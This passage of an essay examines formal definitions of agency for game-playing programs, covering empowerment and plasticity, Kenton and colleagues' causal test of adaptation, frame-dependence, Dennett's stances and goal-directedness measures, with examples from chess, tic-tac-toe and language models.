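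A set between these extremes would contain the policies that the same program follows under different instructions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that deterministic behaviour can carry information in this way. Suppose an experimenter secretly flips a fair coin to decide whether to tell a deterministic engine to win or to lose. If the engine opens differently in the two cases, its first move carries 1 bit of information to the next board. This set depends on the program, since an engine that ignores its instructions would score zero. Using this set also makes agency depend on whether a program has more than one setting, which seems an odd requirement for a champion chess program.

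### A Bellman equation for plasticity

Researchers have also looked for the policy that boards influence most. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, do this with a *Bellman equation*, which expresses the value of a situation as an immediate reward plus the value of the situation that follows. If the player took action a in state s, reaches state s′ and then takes action a′, the equation is

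V(s, a) is the maximum over policies π of the average of log [π(a′ | s, a, s′) / q(a′ | s, a)] + γV(s′, a′).

Here q is the probability of the next action given s and a but not s′. The logarithm is large when seeing s′ makes the action much easier to predict. The factor γ, which was 0.9 in the experiments, makes later rewards count for less. Lucas and Precup prove that a search for the best policy can skip all policies that involve chance.

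One test of the equation used an example with two states and two actions. In state 1 the player's action determines the next state, and in state 0 it has no effect. The best policy takes action 1 in state 0 and action 0 in state 1. It reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity but had zero empowerment because, like the chess engine, it is deterministic. The policy with the most empowerment chooses at random in both states.

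The figure of 0.92 is less certain as a measure of directed information. Lucas and Precup acknowledge that the quantity their equation maximises does not match the definition of plasticity. If state 0 leads to either state with equal probability, the player is in state 1 a third of the time, and 0.92 bits is the plain mutual information between state and action. Directed information would be about 0.67 bits per step, because what comes next is partly predictable from the player's previous action.

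In a larger test, the player could cross a bridge to one of two rooms. In one room it could move freely, and in the other every action sent it to a random square. The plasticity-maximising player went to the random room, where its observations would be least predictable and it would have no control. A chess player with the same aim would look for the opponent whose replies were hardest to predict, whether or not it could beat that opponent. High plasticity therefore does not indicate good play, and the definition of agency requires only that plasticity be above zero.

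### Is the environment an agent too?

The mirror result implies that if both quantities are above zero for the player, they are also above zero for the environment. This is easy to accept in chess, where the environment includes an opponent, but harder to accept for the gambling machine with five levers. The player's choice of lever affects the machine's payouts, and the payouts affect which lever the player pulls next. So if a player who responds to payouts and sometimes chooses at random counts as an agent, the machine must also count as one.

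In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) require an agent to be the active source of its interaction with the environment, and they doubt that statistical measures of influence can identify that source. Diving off a cliff into the sea is an action and falling off it is not, even though the two paths are nearly the same and gravity and air determine the motion for most of the way down in both cases. Measuring where the energy comes from doesn't identify the source of the interaction either, since a gliding bird is acting even though the wind supplies most of the energy.

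They propose that an agent sometimes changes the conditions under which it and the environment affect each other. The diver does so with one push at the edge. In the extreme case, the only change an agent can make may be to stop the interaction. This distinguishes the gambler from the machine, because only the gambler can walk away. A chess program that can resign would also qualify, although it seems strange that removing that option could matter so much to whether the program is an agent.

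Another reply is to accept the symmetry and treat agency as relative to a reference frame, which includes a boundary between the system and its surroundings. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can judge whether a system is an agent without first choosing such a frame. One of their examples, taken from the computer scientist Nan Jiang, is a learning program whose random number generator may lie inside or outside the boundary.

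This choice can change whether AlphaGo Zero counts as an agent, even though the code and the game stay the same. If the random number generator is treated as part of the program, the program at τ = 1 chooses partly at random and has 1.33 bits of empowerment in the example above. If the generator is treated as outside the program, the random numbers are among the program's observations, so it responds to them deterministically and its empowerment is zero.

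### The missing goal

Neither quantity measures what the player is trying to achieve. In the counter game, the third player has no aim, and its scores would be the same if it preferred the counter's square to the empty one. Influence can also be useless. In a lost chess position against a perfect opponent, a player may have dozens of moves that lead to different boards but all lose. If the player observed only the final result, its empowerment would be zero.

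Counting only results doesn't fully solve the problem. Against the same opponent, a position from which the player could win, draw or lose gives log₂ 3 bits, and the ability to lose adds as much to that figure as the ability to win. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this point for the information that a course of events gives about which goal somebody was pursuing, which can never exceed empowerment. Rewiring the controls so that every goal produces the outcome of a different one leaves this information unchanged, even though every attempt fails. In the engine example, an observer who knew that the instructions to win and to lose had been swapped would still learn 1 bit from the first move.

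Barandiaran and colleagues would also require an agent to act according to norms of its own. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body and affect what happens next, but they are not actions because they don't follow any norm of the person's own. A bacterium that swims towards food does qualify, since it has to keep feeding to survive. They don't count a designer's standard as the system's own norm, so AlphaZero is not an agent on their account. Its designers chose the goal of winning, and the program continues to exist whether it wins or loses.

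Flint's target configuration is a weaker requirement, and a chess engine meets it, but almost anything meets some version of it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees, which an observer could describe as having that goal. A rock could be described as having the goal of rolling downhill. Adding a goal to the definition therefore helps only if there is also a principle for deciding which goals count, such as whether the goal helps an observer predict what the system will do. Inferring a goal from a player's moves requires the same kind of principle.

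### Thermostats and frozen networks

A thermostat seems to have influence in both directions, since the temperature switches the heater and the heater changes the temperature. A thermostat that always switches at the set temperature is deterministic, so it has no empowerment under its own policy. Over all policies, the choice between on and off can carry up to 1 bit per reading. By either measure, the thermostat and the deterministic chess engine both count as having influence in both directions, or neither does.

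Franklin and Graesser accept that a thermostat is an agent, remarking that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes of a definition. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a textbook section, also counts it as an agent, with built-in preferences. This is reasonable if "agent" is a tool for analysing systems, as a well-known textbook that Franklin and Graesser quote describes it. It is less helpful to anyone who wants to know whether a chess program differs in kind from a thermostat.

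Counting bits also doesn't work as a measure of degrees of agency, even though it puts White, with 4.32 bits, above the thermostat, with one. A player that picks its first move by rolling a 20-sided die reaches the full 4.32 bits with its own policy, while a deterministic grandmaster program has zero. Adding plasticity doesn't fix the ranking, because the player drawn to the random room would score well on it.

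A more promising reply distinguishes reacting from learning. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) notes that purely reactive control can produce high plasticity, and proposes reporting plasticity alongside a measure of how much the system's parameters change. Abel and colleagues suggest a related variant that measures how much observations influence the player's policy or internal state instead of its actions. A thermostat's rule never changes, so the thermostat would score zero on both parameter change and influence on policy. MENACE, whose operator alters its beads after every game, would score above zero over a series of games.

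A network frozen during a match would score zero, as the thermostat would. Its search tree does change with each board, so it would pass if internal state counts, but so would a thermostat that stored its last reading. Measuring change inside the player therefore separates learning systems from fixed ones, but it does not separate a fixed chess champion from a thermostat. It also does not show whether the change is related to the effects of the player's actions. A thermostat wired by mistake to a cooler would keep cooling a cold room, and a learning system could keep changing its parameters without correcting a similar error. Bits of influence do not measure whether a player would adapt if its moves had different effects.

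## Whether a player would adapt if its moves had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

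A record of a system's behavior isn't enough to tell whether it meets this definition, because the definition concerns what the system would do if the world worked differently. Testing that requires changing how the world works, at least in a thought experiment. The amount of information in the moves doesn't matter. A player that chooses its first move by rolling a 20-sided die fails the test, because it would roll the same die under any rules.

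### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues explain the idea with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy. It reaches the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. A mouse that chooses right finds the cheese if it goes right and the cheese is there, or if it slips left and the cheese is there instead:

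pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Going left succeeds with probability 0.30, so the mouse should go right. A clockwork mouse that can only go right would do equally well. The two would behave differently only if somebody changed p or q.

| p | q | Choosing right succeeds | Choosing left succeeds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
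| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

A *causal graph* has a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The mouse's choice D influences its position X, which influences whether it gets the cheese, U, so the graph is D → X → U. D, X and U are the *object-level* variables. For each one, Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how it depends on the variables that influence it. The mechanism for X is p, the one for U is q, and the one for D is the mouse's policy.

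An experimenter can intervene on either type of variable. An object-level intervention sets a value once and leaves the mechanism alone, as when somebody puts the mouse on the left-hand square. A mechanism intervention changes how the value is determined, as when somebody starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten. The mouse can adapt to this change only if it can find out about it. Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining many trials. The experimenter makes the mechanism intervention in all of them, waits until the mouse's behaviour settles, and then records its policy. An object-level intervention happens in a single trial after that, too late for the mouse to adapt.

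If the mouse switches from right to left when q falls to 0.1, the graph gets an arrow from the mechanism for the cheese to the mechanism for the choice. This arrow points the opposite way from the arrows between the object-level variables, because the mouse chooses before it finds out about the cheese. The clockwork mouse's graph has no such arrow.

### Finding decisions by experiment

Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure that finds the agents in a system without anyone saying beforehand which variables are decisions:

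1. Take any two variables, including mechanisms. Hold all the others fixed from outside and set the first to different values. If the second responds, draw an arrow from the first to the second. Repeat this for every pair, in both directions.
2. For each arrow from one mechanism to another, cut the first mechanism's object-level variable off from everything it affects, and check whether the second mechanism still responds. Then restore those effects, cut off the second mechanism's object-level variable in the same way, and check whether the response disappears.
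3. If both answers are yes, label the second object-level variable a decision and the first a *utility*, meaning something an agent values for its own sake. Decisions and utilities that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The two checks in step 2 separate what the mouse values from what it uses as a means. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese equally often on every square, slipping no longer matters and the mouse's policy stops responding to p. This shows that its position was only a means. The cheese affects nothing else in the graph, so there are no links from it to cut, and the policy still responds to q. If the experimenter instead puts the mouse on a random square regardless of its choice, the choice makes no difference and the policy stops responding to q. The choice is therefore a decision, and the cheese is its utility.

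Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure labels everything correctly under five assumptions:

- Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, its decisions can affect its utilities, and no two agents share a utility.
- Every agent chooses the best policy after every mechanism intervention, given the policies of the others.
- An agent that has several equally good policies always picks among them in the same fixed order.
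- Nothing except a decision changes for the sake of its effects.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

The second assumption excludes every real chess player, since none plays perfectly. With weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds decisions whose policies respond to the available interventions, but it may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

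The first assumption can fail because of how someone draws the graph. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a human and a robot helper share a utility, and the procedure wrongly merges them into one agent. It would also merge two chess opponents if the graph had a single variable for the result. Reversing which final positions count as a win for White would change both players' policies, so the procedure would connect both players' moves to the same utility. Giving each player a separate score variable avoids the problem.

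### A frozen policy in a changed game

Kenton and colleagues conclude that a frozen policy is generally not an agent, because most reinforcement learning policies would change only if someone retrained them in the new environment. The process that trained the policy is an agent. They also argue that a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would go on switching as before if someone replaced its heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the replacement, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

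Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This may be a reason to attribute agency to the training process, even though the frozen policy is what beats people at chess.

The result holds only "in general", because a network with fixed parameters can still respond to information about its environment if its input includes that information. For example, a suitably trained model that receives a record of its own pulls and payouts on a five-lever gambling machine will mostly settle on whichever lever pays best. If somebody makes a different lever the best one before the game starts, the same model will mostly settle on that lever instead, with no change to its parameters.

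### When three in a row loses

Kenton and colleagues' definition is easy to apply to tic-tac-toe, though they don't discuss board games. Suppose the rules change so that a player who completes a row loses. The legal moves and their effects on the board stay the same, and only the mechanism for the result changes, much as moving the cheese changed what each square was worth to the mouse.

*Move first, and become unbeatable* (Pan, 2022) analyses this version. X, who moves first, can always draw by taking the centre and then playing the square directly opposite each of O's moves. No line through the centre can be all X, because O holds one end of it. X could complete a line along an edge only if O had completed the opposite edge a move earlier, in which case O would already have lost. If X opens on a corner or a side, O can win.

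The centre is therefore a good opening under both rules, so a tester who looked only at first moves might wrongly conclude that a player had failed to adapt. A better test position has X on 5 and O on 3, with X to move. Under the new rule, 7 still draws, and every other move loses against a good opponent. The responsive policy that earlier drew an ordinary game plays 1 here. O can then reply with 8, and X will lose whatever it does. The policy loses immediately by filling 9, which completes the diagonal 1-5-9 and would have won the ordinary game.

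A frozen network on its own does no better. It gives the same move probabilities as before because its input doesn't include the new rule. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* describes a similar experiment in chess, in which a network trained on standard positions played tournaments against five weakened versions of an engine. It came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the starting pieces. It came last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network still won 76 of its 500 Horde games, 45 as Black.

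The network used the same rule for turning positions into moves in all three games, so those wins are not evidence of adaptation in Kenton and colleagues' sense. Capturing pieces is usually good in standard chess, so the network already tended to capture, which happened to suit Black's new goal. To show adaptation, a tester has to compare policies before and after the change, because good results under the new rules can have other causes.

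A full search that receives the new rule does adapt. The remaining squares in the test position can be filled in at most 7! = 5,040 orders, so a program can follow every line of play to its end, score it under the new rule and find 7. But the program needs a way to take in the new rule. Ordinary Stockfish searches millions of positions and still cannot play Horde as Black, because its built-in goal is checkmate and White has no king, so the researchers had to use Fairy-Stockfish, a version for chess variants. If an engineer has to edit the goal, one could say that the engineer adapted rather than the program. That objection doesn't apply to general game-playing programs, which *Learning to Play* contrasts with AlphaZero. They read a description of the rules in a formal language and build their own inputs and outputs from it, whereas people designed AlphaZero's for each game.

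A program that searches with the new rule but keeps its old value network adapts only partly. Suppose it looks two moves ahead from the test position, to X on 1 and O on 8. The old network gives this position a value near +1, because X is about to complete a diagonal, but its true value is now −1. The program avoids losing moves when its search reaches the end of the game, but otherwise it relies on outdated values. A longer search solves the problem in tic-tac-toe, but the end of a chess game is usually too far away, so a chess program of this kind might adapt in the endgame and still play its openings as if nothing had changed.

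A player with a learned model of the rules, such as MuZero, has no separate rule that anyone could replace. Its search uses a network that learned what happens when somebody completes a row. If the network's parameters are frozen, it will keep predicting that a completed row wins, even after the program loses every game by completing one. If training continues, the model will learn the new rule from the program's own games, without anyone writing it down.

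The whole training process therefore adapts, though sometimes slowly. Suppose that long training on the ordinary game has left one box of MENACE, the matchbox machine, with 20 beads for a row-completing move and 2 for another square. The machine has to lose 18 times with the first move before the two are equally likely. If the box has no beads left for the second square, the machine can never learn to play there. A training process can thus adapt to some rule changes but not others.

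| Player | Where the new rule enters | Does its policy change? |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network alone | Nowhere | No |
| Full search with the new rule | The results of imagined games | Yes, at once |
| Limited search with the new rule and the old value network | The results of imagined games that reach an end | Only where the search reaches the end |
| Frozen player with a learned model of the rules | Nowhere | No |
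| Whole training process | The results of real games | Yes, after enough games |
| Language model told the rule in words | The text it receives | Yes, if it can use what it has read |

### Language models and new rules

A language model's parameters stay fixed while it plays, but adding one sentence to its prompt can change its moves. Kenton and colleagues' method reliably classifies people as agents because people usually adapt when they learn that their actions have different consequences, and it is easy to tell them this in words. The same reasoning applies to a language model that uses what it is told.

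Reasoning models in 2025 did not always adapt when a familiar problem was changed. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) tested them on slightly altered versions of well-known problems. One prompt stated that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

Other models from that year could work out the effects of new rules quite well. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the outcomes of 121 variants of tic-tac-toe, most of them new. In some variants, a player who completes a row loses (*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, 2025). For the 78 games where the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play, GPT-5's average predictions accounted for 82% of the variation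 in those results. The figure was 62% for people who had never played the games and 31% for GPT-4 when it answered without reasoning first. This is evidence that GPT-5 could tell what a new rule implied, but the models didn't have to choose any moves.

Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, tested actual play. Their software generates new two-player card games with betting, so the models could not have memorised solutions, and each model receives the rulebook before it plays. On 27 games for which the researchers had computed perfect strategies, frontier models did as well as perfect play would, while weaker models lost to it. In another test, models played against a fixed program and won about 0.7 chips more per game when they were told its strategy than when they played the same games without being told. An opponent's policy is part of a player's environment, so knowing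 it gave the models information about what their moves would lead to. This comes close to the test that Kenton and colleagues propose.

Changing the wording of a game tests whether a player can handle the same game under a different description, not whether it would adapt if its moves had different effects. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe as a game in which players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers fit on a 3 by 3 grid whose rows, columns and diagonals all add up to 15, so the two games are equivalent. They also tried a harder version, with 5 added to every number. Gemini 3 Flash chose a perfect move 99.5% of the time in both ordinary tic-tac-toe and the harder version, while the smaller GPT-5 nano fell from 88.0% to 78.5%.

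These disguised games change the names of the moves but otherwise keep the correct policy, while a game in which three in a row loses keeps the names but requires a different policy. A tester needs both kinds of change to tell whether a player is responding to the effects of its moves or to their descriptions. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) found that even a change of layout or characters could make language models learn a game more slowly when its rules stayed the same.

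Models have more trouble when nobody tells them what has changed. *SciGame* (2026) tests whether models can discover scientific laws, including altered ones. On one set of altered laws, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 9.7% of attempts when it received a fixed set of observations and in 16.7% when it could choose its own experiments. GPT-5.6 Terra did worse when it chose its own, dropping from 8.3% to 1.4%. *SciGame* suggests that familiar expectations keep models from accepting the altered laws. These low scores show that the result of Kenton and colleagues' test for agents can depend on how the tester announces the change. They do not show that a model isn't an agent, because the test assumes that the player can find out about the change.

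### Four choices behind a verdict

A single AlphaZero system contains a network that fails the test, a search that passes if somebody supplies the new rules, and a training process that passes after enough games. Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency is relative to a reference frame. If they are right, nobody can say which of the three is the agent without first choosing a frame. They start from the account by Barandiaran and colleagues, which they divide into four conditions: an agent is an individual with a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and steers what happens to it in light of them. They then argue that each condition depends on a choice.

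Their first premise is that most systems have several plausible boundaries. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that the choice of boundary has mathematical consequences. Programs that play video games often shrink the screen image before their network receives it, and this step could belong to the program or to its environment.

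Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and one possible action, which earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can't tell the situations apart and predicts 0.5 for both. If we count the step that hides the difference as part of the learner, the correct predictions are 1 and 0, and the learner is wrong every time. If we count that step as part of the environment, there is only one situation, with an average reward of 0.5, and the learner is exactly right. A standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 under the second description but only −0.5 under the first, even though rewards are never negative.

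This supports the first premise, but Jiang also points out that the learning algorithm does the same thing wherever an observer draws the boundary. Moving the boundary changes what counts as a correct value or an optimal policy, but it doesn't change the learner's predictions.

The second premise is that the source of an action depends on which variables an observer includes. Kenton and colleagues accept that this is true of their own procedure. If somebody leaves the cheese out of the mouse's graph, the procedure labels the mouse's position a "utility", as if the mouse valued the right-hand square for its own sake. If they leave out the mouse's choice instead, the procedure can label the position a decision.

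The graph's level of detail also affects which parts of a system appear as agents. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system made of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts their rewards. A detailed graph shows two agents with different utilities, since the actor follows the critic's advice and the critic tries to predict accurately. A coarser graph shows a single agent that seeks reward. Both graphs are accurate, but an analyst who drew the detailed one and counted only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the whole system was not trying to influence its environment.

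The third premise is that a system has a goal only relative to some principle for deciding which goals count, as the examples of the broken thermostat and the rock showed. Even a player that moves at random fits some goal, because every move is optimal for an empty goal that gives every outcome the same value.

The fourth premise, about adaptation, applies directly to the changed-rules test. Abel and colleagues point out that one observer could count any change of output as adaptation, while another could say that a policy never adapts if it always gives the same answer to the same input. The same choice arises for MENACE and the language model. MENACE's policy stays fixed if it includes the rule for changing the beads. The language model's moves on a given board change with the rulebook, but its response to the rulebook and board together is fixed.

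In some games, changing the rules is part of play. *Baba is LLM* (van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn, 2025) tests language models on Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing blocks with words on them. A new rule is therefore part of the board position, and a fixed policy can take it into account.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on the frame because it requires all four conditions. The conclusion needs slightly more than their four premises, because two conditions could each hold in some frames but never in the same one, and the system would then not be an agent in any frame. The conclusion follows for a system that meets all four conditions in one frame and loses one of them when an observer changes a single choice. The language model is plausibly such a system, if one accepts that it pursues the goal of winning. Abel and colleagues present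 their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work.

### Frames that predict better

One could object that these choices are not arbitrary, because some frames lead to better predictions. Describing a rock as wanting to reach the bottom of a hill adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity alone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that treating a system as having beliefs and desires makes sense when it is useful. Abel and colleagues suggest that this idea could become a rule for choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory power, but they leave open which rule would be best.

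Prediction eliminates many frames, but the tic-tac-toe test shows that it can leave more than one. Suppose a program has a frozen policy that plays 1 in the test position, and somebody announces that three in a row now loses. For a game an hour later, an observer who treats the policy as a fixed rule correctly predicts 1, while an observer who treats the player as trying to win wrongly predicts 7. If the developers then retrain the program for long enough under the new rule, the second observer's prediction becomes correct. Each frame works for a different period and a different set of parts, so the better one depends on what somebody wants to predict. An opponent who has to play the program in an hour should study the fixed policy, while someone deciding whether to restart its training should ask what the training rewards.

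This answers part of the objection. Once the question is fixed, the choice of frame is often no longer arbitrary, and an experiment can then settle whether the player adapts. Abel and colleagues' claim that agency is relative to a frame still holds, but it does not support the idea that all frames are equally good.

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether an observer can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs that follow Bayes' rule, and its outputs as the best actions for some goal given those beliefs, which don't have to be true. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the player may not see the whole state. Biehl and Virgo don't compare predictions or consider how the machine came into being. They note that leaving out the machine's origin separates their approach from that of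 Kenton and colleagues.

The two approaches differ on whether a table that lists a perfect move for every position in ordinary tic-tac-toe is an agent. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the table still completes rows. It is not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' approach, because its policy doesn't change. It can still be one under Biehl and Virgo's, because its moves are the best ones for a player that wants to win and believes that three in a row wins.

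Their definition also depends on a choice of interpretation, since it defines an agent as the machine together with an interpretation. The table also passes if the observer assumes the empty goal, under which every move is optimal, so consistency alone does not show that the table's goal is to win.

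## Inferring a goal from the moves and from inside the network

Someone who says that a chess program is trying to win is attributing a goal to it. They can look for evidence of that goal in the program's moves or in the computation that produces them.

### Dennett's chess-playing computer

Daniel Dennett used a chess-playing computer to explain three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the *physical stance*, an observer works out the computer's next move from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, the observer assumes that the program works as its programmers intended and predicts the move from the program's instructions. From the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the computer as a player that wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and chooses sensibly.

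An observer taking the physical stance could in principle predict everything the computer does, including what happens when a chip overheats, but nobody could finish the calculation. The design stance works for a machine like MENACE, whose operator can count the beads, but nobody could use it to predict the move of a network with a hundred million parameters before the clock runs out. An observer taking the intentional stance needs none of this detail. If only one legal move avoids immediate checkmate, the observer can predict that move knowing only that the program plays well. The prediction is vaguer when several moves are about equally good. It can fail when the program has a bug, and the observer then has to go back to the design.

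Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, has pointed out that an amateur playing a far stronger opponent can be almost sure of losing without being able to predict the opponent's moves. An amateur who could predict every move would be just as strong, since they could play the predicted moves themselves. A player rated 800 points above an opponent on the Elo scale can expect to score about 99%, however surprising the individual moves are. A goal becomes plausible when surprising moves keep leading to the same result. Surprise alone doesn't suggest a goal, because a random player's moves are even harder to predict.

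People disagree about whether this makes an engine worth calling an agent. In the online discussion *Why do we care about agency for alignment*, one contributor listed Stockfish among the systems that are useful to model as agents. Another had thought that "agency" meant a capacity to set one's own final goals, and could not see how the concept helped anyone understand Stockfish. The first replied that an agent is anything people can usefully model as having goals, whatever those goals are and wherever they came from. Someone who models Stockfish this way can predict that it will beat them without knowing how it works inside. The contributor also argued that the model becomes more useful as the player gets stronger. Knowing that the former world champion Garry Kasparov wants to win helps you predict whether he will beat you more than a scan of his brain would.

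If an engine can either capture a queen or force checkmate, an observer can predict its choice from the goal of winning but not from its rating. The goal therefore helps predict individual moves, even if, as the objector could answer, a rating already predicts the win. Whether that is enough to make the engine an agent depends on the definition. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, reserves "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of agency. By that standard, somebody would have to look inside Stockfish to find out whether it is an agent.

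### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the physical and intentional stances into two kinds of mathematical description, leaving out the design stance. A *device* description maps inputs directly to outputs. An *agent* description names a goal and assumes that the player mostly takes the best action for it. Let D be the probability that the device descriptions together give to the moves an observer saw, and G the probability that the agent descriptions give to them. If the observer starts with no preference between the two kinds, Bayes' rule gives

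P(agent | moves) = G / (G + D).

Three of Dennett's examples illustrate the comparison. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics than from a wish to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description, "heat when it is too cold", and the goal, "keep the room near the set temperature", are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network is purely reactive if it plays without search, but "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than the mechanical one, which consists mostly of a huge list of weights.

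Orseau and colleagues tested the idea on a triangle that they steered around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next step from a table, according to its last step and what is in front of it. With four possible last steps and six kinds of square, the table has 24 entries, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible tables. The calculation covers them all by updating the probabilities for each entry as the triangle moves. If the triangle has been in the same situation n times and gone left k of those times, the probability that it goes left next is (k + 1)/(n + 4). A consistent reaction therefore has a probability of 1/4 the first time, then 2/5, then 3/6, and soon becomes easy to predict. The agent descriptions have four possible goals, one for each balloon, and allow for some proportion of mistakes.

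The scores below are negative natural logarithms of the probabilities D and G, so a lower score means a better prediction.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Along the walls, turning at each corner | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
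| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The straight path makes "agent" about 940 times as probable as "device". The long detour still counts as the work of an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach and few wandering paths would get there.

In the fifth path, the method favours the agent description only if that description allows the triangle to change its goal on the way. Without that allowance, the agent description scores 92.1 and the method classifies the triangle as a device. For the random path, the method gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but it compares only two kinds of description, and both fit this path poorly. Giving every direction a probability of 1/4 would have scored 138.6, better than either.

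The observer's starting assumptions also matter. If the observer weights every possible program by its length, as AIXI does, one of the device programs will contain a planner and a goal of its own. The "agent" description can then never beat the "device" description by more than a fixed amount, set by the length of that planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising device programs that take a long time to run. But almost everything may then look like an agent, because agent descriptions aren't penalised for the time spent planning. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals.

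### How well a goal predicts a policy

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the choice between two categories with a measure, *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). The measure starts with a utility function U, which gives a number to each outcome according to how good it is for the supposed goal. Players may pursue the same goal with different degrees of success. For each level of success, the method takes the most random policy that achieves it, so that it assumes nothing else about the player. It then finds which of these policies best predicts the real one, and subtracts the score of a uniform guess:

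MEG(π) = the maximum over π′ of the average of Σ [log π′(d | o) − log(1/n)].

Here π is the player's policy and π′ ranges over the maximum-entropy policies for U. The sum runs over the player's decisions. At each one, o is what the player has observed, d is the option it takes and n is the number of options. The average is over the choices that π makes. For a single decision, the maximum-entropy policies all have the form

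π′(d) = e^(βU(d)) / Σ e^(βU(b)),

where the sum runs over all options b, and β measures how reliably the player picks better options. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it settles on the best option.

Suppose a player has three moves. A wins and B and C lose, so U is 1 for A and 0 for the others. The player chooses A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. The best prediction sets e^β / (e^β + 2) = 0.8, so e^β = 8. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the player's move is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.1 = −0.64. For a uniform guess, the average is ln(1/3) = −1.10. The player's MEG is therefore −0.64 − (−1.10) = 0.46, out of a possible 1.10.

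The same calculation for other players and positions gives:

| Winning moves | What the player does | MEG for winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Always plays A | 1.10 |
| A | Plays A 80%, B 10%, C 10% | 0.46 |
| A | Chooses evenly among all three | 0 |
| A | Always plays B | 0.41 |
| A and B | Always plays A | 0.41 |
| All three, or none | Anything | 0 |

The player that always picks B scores 0.41 because a negative β also counts. Someone who loses on purpose still has a goal that involves winning, because they are trying to avoid it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could instead give such players a negative score.

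Doubling all the utilities leaves MEG unchanged, because β halves to compensate. MEG is zero for any goal that the player's decisions can't affect, such as a puzzle solver's goal of getting a particular puzzle next.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where the player has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. Wind sometimes blows the player a square too far towards the edge. They first measured policies that act at random some of the time. As the share of random actions rose from 10% to 50%, MEG for the real reward fell from 2.4 to 0.2. They also had an algorithm search for the utility function that best predicted each policy, and MEG for that function fell from 26.1 to 2.9.

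Next, they enlarged the goal from one square to four, which made the task easier. MEG for the real reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. The overall fall makes sense because doing well at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed between 32 and 36. The player always headed for the nearest part of the enlarged goal, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the reward it was optimal for.

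These worlds are tiny, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be intractable in large ones. For chess, it would require values for far too many positions.

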